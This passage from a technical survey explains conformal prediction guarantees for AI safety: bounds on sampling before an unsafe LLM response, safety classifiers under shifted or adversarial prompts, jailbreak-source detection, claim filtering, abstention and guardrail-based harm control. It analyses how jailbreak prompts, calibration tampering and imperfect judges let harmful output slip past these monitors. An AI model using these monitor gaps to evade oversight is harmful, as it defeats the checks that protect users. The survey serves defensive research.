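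If each response to a prompt is unsafe with probability p, the position T of the first unsafe response follows a geometric distribution. For p = 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the first unsafe response comes no earlier than about the 1,050th. Some prompts could need around 100 million responses before an unsafe one became likely, so nobody can observe T for every prompt. Davidov and colleagues treat this like a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know only that T is larger than the number of responses they tried. Their method works as follows:

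1. Sample responses to a set of training prompts, have a classifier judge whether each response is safe, and train a model to predict T from the prompt.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, choose a probability of testing it, so that the expected total number of responses stays within a budget.
3. Sample responses to the selected prompts, up to a cap based on the predicted T.
4. Estimate how often T is below the predicted bound. Give each tested prompt a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being tested, to make up for the prompts left out.
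5. Choose the highest bounds for which the estimated miss rate stays at or below α.

The result is a bound L(x) for each new prompt x, which takes a single prediction and no further sampling. With probability at least 1−δ over the data, the share of prompts for which T is at least L is no lower than

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ)/n),

where γ is the largest possible weight and n is the number of calibration prompts. This is a calibration-conditional guarantee, so it applies to the one system that a developer actually builds.

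The main test used the small open model Llama 3.2 1B and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. The model wrote the second half of each sentence, and an automatic classifier judged whether the result was toxic. With about 20,000 prompts for calibration, γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees about 85.6% coverage for a 90% target. In five repetitions, measured coverage was close to 90% at every sampling budget, with little variation. A simpler scheme that ignored the prompt when allocating the budget gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

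The budget also limits how reassuring the bounds can be. To keep γ at 2, the method caps every bound at twice the average number of responses allowed per calibration prompt. With an average of 1,000 responses per prompt, no bound can exceed 2,000, even for a prompt that would produce a million safe responses in a row. In the experiments, the cap was always below 2,400. A 90% guarantee also permits an unsafe response before the bound for one prompt in ten, and the method counts a mildly toxic sentence the same as a dangerous one.

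Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bounds to compare models and to decide which prompts need more resource-intensive safety checks. But the guarantee holds only on average over prompts drawn independently from the same source as the calibration prompts, and it does not cover users who are trying to provoke a harmful response. It also doesn't hold within a group of prompts selected by their bounds, so a developer who exempted the prompts with the highest bounds from further checks could not assume that 90% of those bounds were correct.

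## Does the guarantee survive changing conditions and hostile users?

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for cases that are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A new scanner, a change of season, a determined attacker or the system's own decisions can break this condition.

Suppose a hospital calibrates on X-rays of which 80% are sharp and 20% are blurred. At the threshold for 90% coverage, the prediction sets miss the diagnosis for 5% of sharp images and 30% of blurred ones, for an overall miss rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The hospital then uses the system in its emergency department, where 80% of the images are blurred. The miss rate there is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%.

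The proof of coverage assumes that a new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so it lands in the top tenth of the ranks 10% of the time. The model and threshold haven't changed, but blurred images, which tend to have high scores, are now four times as common. As a result, new scores land in the top tenth 25% of the time.

Statisticians have developed four main repairs. Each one replaces exchangeability with something else that the user has to know, assume or collect.

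### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the user knows how the mix of inputs has changed, the calibration cases can be weighted to match the new mix. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by the frequency of its input in the new conditions divided by its frequency in the old ones. In the example, a blurred image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a sharp one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The threshold is the score at which the running total of the weights, from the lowest score up, reaches 1−α of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new case, which goes at the top of the list because its true score is unknown.

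The ranking argument still holds in a modified form. Given all n+1 cases in no particular order, the chance that any one of them is the new case is proportional to its weight, instead of 1/(n+1).

Suppose the hospital has 80 sharp and 20 blurred calibration images, and the new image is blurred. The sharp images have a total weight of 20, the blurred ones 80, and the new image 4, which makes 104. At most 10% of that weight, or 10.4, may lie above the threshold. The new image accounts for 4, which leaves enough for one blurred image and nine sharp ones. Ordinary calibration would leave nine images above the threshold, and more than half of them would typically be blurred.

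Weighting reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, which here gives 100²/325, or about 31 images instead of 100. Coverage in any one hospital therefore varies more around its average.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage on unshifted data and 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighting with the true frequency ratio raised coverage to 90.8%. In practice the ratio is unknown, so they also estimated it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no new labels. Coverage with the estimated ratio was 91.0%.

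This test had only five input variables. Estimating the ratio is much harder for images or text, and *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method for such cases. The guarantee also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. If a new disease looks like pneumonia on an X-ray, weights based on the images can't correct for it. Weighting also can't help with a kind of input that never occurred in the old conditions, because the calibration data has no such cases to weight.

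### Limiting the loss of coverage

Sometimes the user expects a change but cannot describe it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound how much coverage can be lost, whatever the data are like. The user fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually higher for more recent cases. Then

coverage ≥ 1−α − Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ,

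where w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by the sum of all the weights, with the new case counting as 1. The term dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if case i and the new case swapped places. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

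Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 with each new case, and the user has the last 1,000 cases. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of 10 percentage points, so a 90% coverage target guarantees only 80% coverage. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the possible loss falls to about 2 points, and the effective sample is about 200 cases. The new case also carries 1% of the total weight, so the threshold is infinite for any error level below 1%, however many old cases the user has. Discounting old data therefore conflicts with the strict error levels that safety functions need.

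The bound is much less useful for abrupt changes. In the X-ray example, the distance between the old and new conditions is 0.6. Actual coverage is 75%, but even a sharper form of the bound for independent cases guarantees only about 7%. Measuring the distance using scores instead of whole cases can give a higher guarantee.

Nobody can calculate the distance from the data in advance, so a hospital cannot use the formula to find its coverage. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningless when the bound is very large, and they recommend the method when the user has some idea of how the data change. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while their weighted version stayed close to the target.

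### Adjusting the error level as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their rule makes the prediction sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the error level the system uses at time t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the rule reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005.

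The proof takes two steps. If αₜ falls below 0, the system returns every possible answer, so it cannot miss and αₜ must rise again. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty, so the system must miss and αₜ falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up all the updates gives

α_T+1 − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses),

and since the left side is limited, the number of misses can't drift far from Tα. If α₁ = α = 0.1, the error rate over T rounds is within 0.905/(0.005 × T), or 181/T, of the target.

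This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chooses, but it can take a long time to become useful. Reducing the guaranteed difference between average and target coverage to one percentage point takes 18,100 rounds, or almost 50 years of daily predictions. Measured performance can be much better. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and found that coverage over two-year windows varied around 90% by no more than would be expected from chance. When the error level was fixed instead, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis.

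*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the stream. A system could meet a 10% error target by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answers the tenth time. The errors can also come all at once, as in this made-up case.

A town uses the rule to forecast the daily peak level of its river, with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.005. The intervals come from a fixed calibration set. On ordinary days, the interval always contains the true level. Then a flood comes, and for seven days each day's peak is above that day's interval.

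| Days | Misses | αₜ at the start | αₜ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| 201–207 (flood) | 7 | 0.0400 | 0.0057 |
| 208–365 | 0 | 0.0057 | 0.0215 |

The error rate for the year is 7/365, or 1.9%, just inside the target, although the forecast was wrong on every day that mattered. The quiet months made things worse by doubling the error level the system was using when the flood began. Even after seven misses in a row, αₜ was still above zero, and the system could have missed twice more before it had to return an unlimited interval.

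A step size ten times as large would not solve the problem. If the quiet days still produced no misses, αₜ would have reached 0.22 by day 201. The system would have missed on the first five days of the flood and then returned unlimited intervals for the next 25 days.

The rule also needs the correct answer after every prediction, which a river gauge provides the same day. If the answers had arrived a week late, the rule would not have adjusted until the flood was over.

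### When only escalated cases get labels

A safety classifier, which screens the prompts that people send to a language model, rarely learns whether it was right. If it lets a prompt through, usually nobody checks. If it passes the prompt to a person, the person can supply a label. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, designed a method for this situation. In each round, the system either returns a prediction set or asks for the label, but never both:

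1. With a small fixed probability, ask for the label and return no prediction.
2. Use the label to work out how each threshold on a fixed list would have done. A threshold earns credit if its set contains the true label, and more credit if the threshold is tight.
3. In all other rounds, pick a threshold at random, favouring those with the best estimated record.

Because the system asks at random, the labelled prompts give a fair picture of the unlabelled ones. With K thresholds and T prompts, the expected coverage is at least

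β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where β is a setting that the user chooses and each request for a label counts as a miss. The system asks for labels in a fraction 1/T^(1/3) of rounds.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled by type of risk. The classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, labelled each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of harm. Its accuracy was 0.785 on 8,584 ordinary test prompts and 0.591 on 6,404 adversarial ones, which people or programs had reworded to get past a filter.

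Measured coverage stayed above the guaranteed minimum on both kinds of prompt, but the sets had to be larger for the adversarial ones. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, coverage on the adversarial prompts was 72% and the average set contained 3 of the 14 classes. For 6,404 prompts and 64 thresholds, the formula guarantees only about 48% coverage at β = 0.75, and no more than about 73% at any β.

The researchers also compared their method with the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, which received the label after every prediction. The adaptive rule gave smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest given that their method used only about 5% of the labels.

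The guarantee covers a hostile stream of prompts only if the attacker fixes the whole stream beforehand, so it does not apply to an attacker who chooses new prompts after seeing earlier responses. Coverage also treats all 14 classes alike, so the method does not limit the missed-alarm rate.

### Inputs altered on purpose

Deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier fail even when they are too small for a person to notice. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) notes that ordinary prediction sets lose their target coverage on such inputs. Robust conformal methods restore that coverage for every change within a stated range, such as those below a certain total size.

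The method raises the threshold by the most an attacker could raise the score. Suppose the permitted changes can move any label's softmax output by at most 0.15. The threshold in the first X-ray example was 0.80, so the robust threshold is 0.95. If the true label's score was at most 0.80 on the original image, it is at most 0.95 on the altered one. The altered image's set therefore contains the true label at least as often as the original image's set would have, which is at least 90% of the time. But a label now needs a softmax output of only 0.05 to enter, so even the easy X-ray's set grows from "normal" to "normal, pneumonia".

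The hard part is finding how far the score can move. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes a common solution, averaging the score over many copies of the input with random noise added. The average can change only slowly as the input changes, so its maximum movement is known. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, get tighter limits by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores, not just their average.

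Protecting the guarantee against hostile inputs requires larger prediction sets, and the increase can be steep. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), an early noise-based method had a flaw in its guarantee, and the corrected version often returns trivial prediction sets. The paper's own method uses software that computes strict limits on a neural network's output. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces computation by using a single noisy copy of each input.

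Attackers can also tamper with the calibration data to lower the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues handle this by finding the most cautious threshold consistent with a given amount of tampering. In the simplest case, if up to 3 of 99 calibration scores could be false, setting the threshold at the 93rd smallest score instead of the 90th is enough. With 10 false scores, the only safe threshold would be infinite.

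All of these guarantees depend on the stated range of changes. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for a camera, but rewriting a harmful request in completely different words is not a small change in any comparable sense.

### When the confidence measure fails too

A selective classifier's error guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. A shift in that distribution can affect both the classifier's answers and the confidence it uses to decide when to abstain.

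Suppose a system answers 80% of its inputs and gets 2% of those answers wrong. Then the inputs change, so that a fifth of them are of a new kind on which the system is right only half the time. If its confidence on the new inputs is low, it abstains on them. Out of 1,000 inputs, it answers 640 and gets about 13 wrong. The error rate is still 2%, and the drop in the answer rate to 64% alerts the operators. If its confidence is high, it answers all 200 new inputs as well, and gets about 113 of its 840 answers wrong. The error rate rises to 13%, but the answer rate also rises, to 84%, so the system seems to be working better than before.

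In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Coverage rose slightly when the other models disagreed with one another or were all right.

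Reweighting cannot fix this, because the questions have not changed and every weight would be equal. Overall coverage can also hide a targeted attack. When an attacker who did not know the answers applied the pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

Hu and Su also tested a defence proposed by another team, in which the system acts only on one-answer sets and passes the rest to a person. On questions where the pressure had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time when the four models' outputs were averaged. The rate was 71% for the largest single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which had also been the most confident before any pressure.

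Lowering α from 10% to 5% reduced the 12% to 2%, but the system then acted alone on only 2.6% of all questions under pressure, down from 9.2%. The evidence covers one kind of pressure and one kind of task, and the 12% comes from about 64 questions per test. It still shows that asking a person when the set is large does not protect against errors that make the set small.

### Detecting a broken guarantee and restoring it

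An alarm can work with unlabelled data, because it only has to detect that new cases look different from the old ones. Restoring coverage requires either new labels or an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested both steps on four classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe. The monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference and raised an alarm if the two differed too much. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as reworded harmful prompts or known attacks. The 800 runs covered five kinds of shift.

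In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But the new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the test measured whether the monitor could detect a large change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. Ordinary variety among harmless prompts can also trigger the alarm. For one classifier, mixing harmless prompts from several sources raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%.

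After an alarm, the system reweighted its calibration prompts, following the approach of Tibshirani and colleagues. These are the approximate results for reworded harmful prompts, with a 90% target:

| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
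| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

The repair failed for three of the four classifiers, and nothing in the system's output showed the failure. The method uses the classifiers' internal representations, which have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, to estimate how much more common each calibration prompt is in the new traffic. With so many dimensions, a simple model could separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. The method therefore treated all the calibration prompts as equally unlike the new traffic and gave them the same minimum weight, which is almost the same as not reweighting them.

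Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage on a different shift, made up of real attack prompts, from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. The failure returned at 128 dimensions. Leong's version also departs from the original theory in several ways, so these coverage figures are measured, not guaranteed. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, which goes beyond a change in the mix of inputs. Leong did not measure the size of the sets, so some of the recovered coverage may come from sets that contain both "safe" and "unsafe", which amount to abstaining.

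Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, worked only on detecting when a stream of jailbreak prompts starts to come from a method that the defenders have never seen. A jailbreak prompt is designed to make a language model give a harmful response that it would normally refuse. For each new prompt, the researchers computed a conformal p-value against each known method, which is roughly the share of that method's calibration prompts that look at least as unusual as the new one. An alarm requires the recent prompts to fit every known method badly, so a switch between known methods should not cause one.

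The experiment used eleven attack methods and four language models, treating each method in turn as unknown and setting the alarm thresholds using only known methods. A detector that uses the last 12 prompts detected the new method in 46% of streams, and one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with a single known method. Detection was much worse for new methods that resembled a known one. The correlation between the detection rate and the distance to the nearest known method was 0.98.

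Qian and colleagues then added the detectors to two existing jailbreak filters and replayed recorded attacks on one of the language models. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. The filters alone stopped 40% and 30% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, and the detectors added 7 to 10 percentage points. These figures assume that escalating a prompt prevents the harmful response. The streams also contained only attacks, whereas a deployed system would have to distinguish them from ordinary traffic.

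## Can harm in a language model's answers be measured and bounded?

Open-ended questions have too many acceptable answers for a prediction set to list, and a long answer can be partly right. Developers therefore need a judge, either a person or another model, to decide whether each calibration answer is correct or harmful. The resulting guarantees apply only to correctness or harm as that judge assesses it.

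One approach is to sample several answers and return those above a confidence threshold. This fails when none of the samples is acceptable. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers per question from five open models and worked out the lowest error rate this approach could reach with those samples. If 150 of 1,000 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among their samples, no threshold can bring the error rate much below 15%.

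Drawing more samples lowered this floor, though with diminishing returns. The floor also depended on what counted as correct. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer met a cutoff, which they set at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. Whether the same answers meet an error target can therefore depend on the cutoff.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid listing answers by letting a single answer stand for the set of all statements that would make it true. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes every possible birthplace in Kentucky, and the answer is correct exactly when that set contains his actual birthplace. Removing details from an answer enlarges its set, just as loosening the threshold enlarges a classifier's prediction set.

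In practice, the method deletes claims:

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, for example by asking the model how sure it is.
3. Have the judge label each claim true or false.
4. For each calibration answer, record the confidence of its most confident false claim. If it has none, record the lowest possible value.
5. Sort these n values and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before.
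6. In a new answer, delete every claim whose confidence is not above the threshold, and merge the rest.

Suppose a developer has 99 calibration answers, sets α = 0.1, and finds that the 90th smallest value is 0.78. A user then asks about Marie Curie. The confidence scores in this example are made up.

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.96 | yes | yes |
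| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| She died in 1934 | 0.84 | yes | yes |
| Both of her prizes were in physics | 0.62 | no | no |
| Her daughter Irène also won a Nobel Prize | 0.55 | yes | no |

The filter removes the false claim and a true one. By the usual ranking argument, the false claim with the highest confidence score in a new answer falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1−α. When it does, the filter removes every false claim.

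Mohri and Hashimoto applied this filtering to GPT-4's answers. The share of fully correct answers rose from about 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test of short biographies, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The filtered answers kept most of their claims.

The guarantee covers only the claims the filter keeps, so an answer with no claims left counts as correct. If the filter keeps "the usual dose is two tablets" in an answer about a medicine but removes "do not take it with alcohol", the answer becomes more dangerous even though everything left in it is true.

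Calibrating on whole answers is important because one wrong claim makes an answer partly wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims is entirely right only 36% of the time. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), which filters the combined answers of several language models, found that calibrating on a pool of individual claims left almost no answer fully correct. With calibration on whole answers, the share of fully correct medical answers rose from 55.7% to 89.8%, just under the 90% target. The filter uses agreement between models as its confidence score, and on FActScore this preserved 3.4 times as many supported claims as the best single model did. The paper warns against treating agreement as proof that a claim is true, and suggests flagging doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

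### How much text survives

Strict targets can remove most of the text. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B on three collections of factual questions. The models could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. For each model and collection, the researchers split 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine. The last column is calculated from the second and fourth.

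| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among those answers | Fully supported, counting empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

At the 95% target, about 83 of every 100 questions got an empty answer, 15 got a fully supported one, and 2 got an answer with at least one unsupported claim. The error rate was 2% among all questions but 11% among those with a non-empty answer.

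Natural Questions was the hardest collection. Across both models and all three collections, the method kept 11% to 43% of claims at the 95% target. Part of the loss comes from the small calibration set, because with 30 questions the 95% threshold is the highest calibration value. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier study by the same two researchers, used a more rigid search procedure. It kept 20% to 60% of claims at a 90% target and 4% to 31% at 95%.

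### Adapting the threshold to the prompt

As with classes of images, a single threshold can be too lenient for some topics and too strict for others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) collected 300 long answers in each of eight categories, such as landmarks and films. The target was 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of filtered answers with no false claims. For answers from the open model Gemma 3 12B, one threshold for all categories gave 65% coverage for artworks and 88% for films.

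The remedy uses two calibration sets. A small neural network learns from the first set to predict the right threshold for each prompt. The system divides each claim's uncertainty score by the predicted threshold, then uses the second set to choose one conformal threshold for all the rescaled scores. Coverage rose to 81% for artworks and fell to 80% for films, and the average gap between a category's coverage and the target shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9.

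The formal guarantee is still marginal, so it does not cover the improvement within categories, which was only observed in testing. A 2024 method by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès guarantees coverage within groups that the user names in advance, using the approach to overlapping groups described earlier. In the Gemma test, it kept coverage between 81% and 83% in every category, but it removed 85% to 93% of the claims, compared with 79% to 89% for the adaptive method.

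The adaptive threshold balanced the categories better, but both it and the single threshold deleted about 81% of the correct claims in Gemma's answers, leaving around five claims per answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's finding that most claims survive therefore depends heavily on the model, the confidence score and the kind of question. The eight categories are topics, so equal coverage across them doesn't protect the answers in which an error would do the most harm.

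### Abstaining from whole answers

Conformal abstention withholds an entire answer when the model seems unsure. A 2024 method by Yadkori and colleagues uses conformal risk control to limit the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. The error rate among the answers given can be much higher, as it was with GPT-6 Luna above.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore target the share of correct answers among the questions answered. The user chooses an answer rate, written 1−α in their paper, and the method calculates a bound:

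share correct among answers ≥ (1−β)/(1−α + 1/(n+1)) × c/n.

Here c is the number of correct answers among the n calibration questions, and 1−β is roughly the share of those correct answers that fall above the threshold. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right, the user wants it to answer half, and 450 of the answers above the threshold are right, the bound is about 89.7%.

That is almost exactly the accuracy on the accepted calibration questions, about 450 out of 500. It makes hardly any allowance for a lucky sample because the proof treats c/n, which only estimates the model's accuracy, as the true probability of a correct answer. The bound is better read as an approximation for large calibration sets. In tests on six question collections, the method's answers were correct 75% of the time on average, the best of the methods compared.

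In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) account for the chance that a sample makes a model look more accurate than it is. Their method resembles Geifman and El-Yaniv's, and chooses the loosest threshold whose upper confidence bound on the error rate is within the limit. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the TriviaQA question set, the models answered between 52% and nearly 100% of questions under a 10% error limit. Under a 5% limit, they answered 24% to 72% when the method found a valid threshold, but for one model it found none in 99 of 100 trials.

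The theorem in the paper requires a correction for trying many thresholds. The experiments skip this correction and still use the loosest threshold that passes, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Skipping the correction had a visible effect in at least one case. On a multiple-choice test with a 5% limit, the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 trials, and the measured error rate in those trials averaged 5.5%.

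| Method | What it limits | Share of which questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Answers with a false claim | All, with empty answers counted as correct |
| Yadkori and colleagues | Wrong answers | All |
| Xu and colleagues | Wrong answers | Those answered, approximately |
| Dong and Shinnou | Wrong answers | Those answered, with probability at least 1−δ |

### Harmful answers

Truth and harm are separate properties. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would pass any factuality filter, and a wrong date in a biography rarely hurts anyone. Limiting harm therefore requires labeling answers for harm rather than accuracy.

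Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a guardrail model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, both to steer a language model and to measure its risk. They define the risk of an answer as 1 minus the guardrail's probability that it is safe. The system works as follows:

1. The language model writes until it reaches the likely end of a claim, such as a full stop.
2. The guardrail scores the text so far.
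3. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the highest unsafe score by a set margin, the system erases the latest claim and the model writes a new one.
4. If the model gets stuck, the system adds random changes to its internal state to produce a different continuation.

To certify a setting, the developer runs it on calibration prompts, averages the risk scores, and adds a margin to get an upper bound, as in the earlier risk-control methods. With 500 prompts, an average score of 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. A second procedure certifies several settings at once, much as Learn then Test does. The proof of the main theorem limits only the average risk, although the theorem is worded as if it limited the risk of each answer.

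Kang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1, with Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma as guardrails, on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. They added strings of text optimised to make the language model comply. Measured risk stayed below a limit of 0.10 at every setting tested, and was the lowest of the six methods compared. The method took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 with stored intermediate results, while generating ten answers and picking the safest took over 40 seconds.

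These risks are scores from the guardrail rather than human judgements of the answers. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. The unsafe categories include violence and hatred of groups, but the risk score doesn't distinguish a mild insult from instructions for mass murder. The weighted losses described earlier could make this distinction.

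Toxic language is a common test because it is easier to score automatically than most other harms. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to estimate, from the language model's internal state at each word or word fragment, the chance that the finished answer will be acceptable. The system stops when this estimate falls below the value the user assigns to abstaining. The method improved selective accuracy on toxicity avoidance and mathematics. On hard mathematics problems, one model's accuracy rose from 16% when it answered every problem to 64% when it abstained on 90% of them, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

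The theory behind this approach shows that stopping early improves the average reward if the chance of success is estimated perfectly, but it gives no bound on how often toxic text gets through. Such a bound would require risk control with a toxicity score as the loss. The bounds discussed earlier, on the time until an unsafe response, address the related problem of repeated sampling.

### When the judge is wrong

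Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If it is used only to measure harm and flags 1% of a system's answers, the true rate is 1%/0.95, or about 1.05%, so the error is small.

The situation changes when the same judge also filters the output. Suppose 20% of 100,000 draft answers are harmful, as might happen with hostile users. Of the 20,000 harmful drafts, the judge flags 19,000 and misses 1,000. The system withholds nearly all the flagged drafts, letting through just enough (818) that the judge would call 1% of the released answers harmful. The system then releases 80,000 harmless answers and 1,818 harmful ones, so the true rate is 2.2%. The gap grows with the share of harmful drafts:

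| Harmful share of drafts | Judged harm after filtering | True harm after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.7% |

Rewriting answers until the judge approves can be worse. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt for which 90% of the model's drafts are harmful. The judge approves 5% of those, which is 4.5% of all drafts, and all of the harmless drafts, which are the other 10%. The final answer is harmful with probability 4.5/14.5, or 31%, although the rate of harm measured by the judge is zero.

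C-SafeGen is vulnerable to this problem. Kang and colleagues prove that the system's answers have the same distribution as the model's own drafts that pass the guardrail, provided that the random changes in step 4 are left out and that an unsafe passage makes the whole answer unsafe. This is the right result if the guardrail is accurate, but otherwise the answers can include harmful drafts that it misclassifies as safe. Real misses are also unlikely to be random, since a guardrail may fail on a whole topic or language, and an attacker can look for such gaps.

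The arithmetic assumes that the judge never flags harmless text. False alarms would raise the measured rate and could partly offset the misses in the total, but the missed answers would still be harmful.

Developers can estimate how much harm the judge misses by having people review a random sample of the answers it approved. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 approved answers are harmful, they would need to review 2,995 and find none harmful, by the calculation used earlier for rare failures. This also assumes that the reviewers can recognise the harm, which is doubtful for subtly flawed medical advice.

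Published checks are much smaller. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label claims and compared its labels with human judgement on 40 of them. The F1 score, which combines missed positives and false positives, was 0.90, and most disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. Those mistakes make the filter delete too much but don't weaken the guarantee. However, even a perfect result on 40 claims would show only that the error rate is below about 7%, at 95% confidence.

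Using one model for several jobs makes mistakes harder to notice. Rehman and Yeh had each model write the answers, split them into claims and check the claims, so the same error could affect both an answer and its label. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses gpt-5-nano to split, label and merge the claims. Xu and colleagues used three different models to judge correctness, which helps as long as the three don't make the same mistakes.

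### What the calibration prompts represent

A bound on average harm also depends on which prompts are averaged. The benchmarks for C-SafeGen consist of harmful requests, so the average risk measured on them is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, but it could be far too low for a new kind of attack. The average could also differ for qualified users asking about dangerous but legitimate subjects, such as doctors asking about overdoses.

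Factuality tests have a similar problem. Rehman and Yeh included only questions with a known answer and usable evidence in Wikipedia. People also ask questions that Wikipedia can't answer, and a model may be more likely to invent answers to those. A developer could instead calibrate on a random sample of real conversations, with people's consent, but would have to label new ones as usage changed and whenever a model update changed the answers.

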